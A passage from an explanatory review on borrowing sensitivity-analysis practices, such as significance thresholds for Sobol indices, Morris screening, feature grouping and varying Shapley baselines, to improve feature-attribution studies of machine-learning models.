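| 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

A threshold keeps small positive errors from adding up to an impossible total, but it also discards inputs with small, real effects, so the sum is too low.

For the satellite network, 209 of the 10,696 weights passed the threshold. The more familiar threshold of 1.96σ would have been far too lenient. If the noise were normally distributed and no weight had any effect, about 267 weights would exceed 1.96σ by chance, but fewer than one would exceed 4σ. The ten largest indices summed to 0.52, and eight of them belonged to weights in the first layer.

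The 209 indices sum to 0.96, but these weights may not explain 96 per cent of the variance. Lowering the threshold to 3σ raises the sum to 1.14, which is impossible for exact indices of independent inputs, so noise still inflates the estimates. The other 10,487 weights could still be important, because many effects too small to detect could matter together and first-order indices miss interactions. Portone and colleagues leave verifying how much of the variance the selected weights explain to future work. In a larger image classifier with 174,128 weights, 1,205 passed the threshold, and their indices summed to 0.28.

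In another test, Portone and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of runs gave a clearly biased index even with 100,000 runs, because the outermost bins were so wide that the input's own effect varied substantially within them. A convergence check alone would not have revealed the bias.

### Habits that attribution studies could adopt

Scholbeck and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysts commonly screen inputs with a method that needs few runs, such as Morris's, before calculating variance-based indices. For a simulator with 100 inputs, calculating total indices from 1,000 sample points takes 102,000 runs. Screening from 20 starting points takes 2,020 runs, and if 15 inputs survive, their indices take another 17,000. Screening can discard an input that matters. To check for this, the analyst can vary all the discarded inputs together as one extra input, which takes 1,000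 more runs. A high total index for this group would mean that at least one of them matters.

Grouping also helps with near-duplicate features. A single score for the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei would not depend on which of them a tree used to split the data. The score could not show which of the three matters most, but neither can a ranking that changes with the random seed.

Saltelli and colleagues advise analysts to focus on the question the model is meant to answer. Sensitivity analysts do not always follow this advice, and Razavi and colleagues complain that their field is still defined more by method than by purpose. Stating the question first would also prevent some disagreements about attribution. For example, a user who wants to know the effect of a small change should choose the raw gradient over gradient times input, regardless of their reputations. Sarpong and Commey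 propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attribution scores.

Scholbeck and colleagues also suggest treating the settings of an explanation method as inputs to a sensitivity analysis. The baseline is an obvious setting to vary. For the earlier function 5x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2 at the point (+1, −1), a baseline of (−1, −1) gives x_1 a Shapley value of 2 and x_2 a value of 0, while a baseline of (+1, +1) gives x_1 a value of 0 and x_2 a value of −14. Changing the baseline therefore reverses which input ranks as more important. Razavi and colleagues report that sensitivity analysts also generally overlook a setting of their own methods, the size of the perturbation, although its effect can be profound. Wong and colleagues did vary some of their own choices, including the limits they used to rescale the metrics, and found that organisations' scores changed little.

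The evidence that these habits improve attribution studies is mostly indirect. Scholbeck and colleagues argue for them from experience in sensitivity analysis but do not test whether they lead to better conclusions. The Morris method's success on handwritten digits is encouraging evidence for screening. The evidence for varying the analyst's choices is stronger, because the choice of masks in the film review experiment determined how the Sobol method compared with occlusion. Such tests show that a result depends on a setting, but the analyst still has to decide which setting fits the question.
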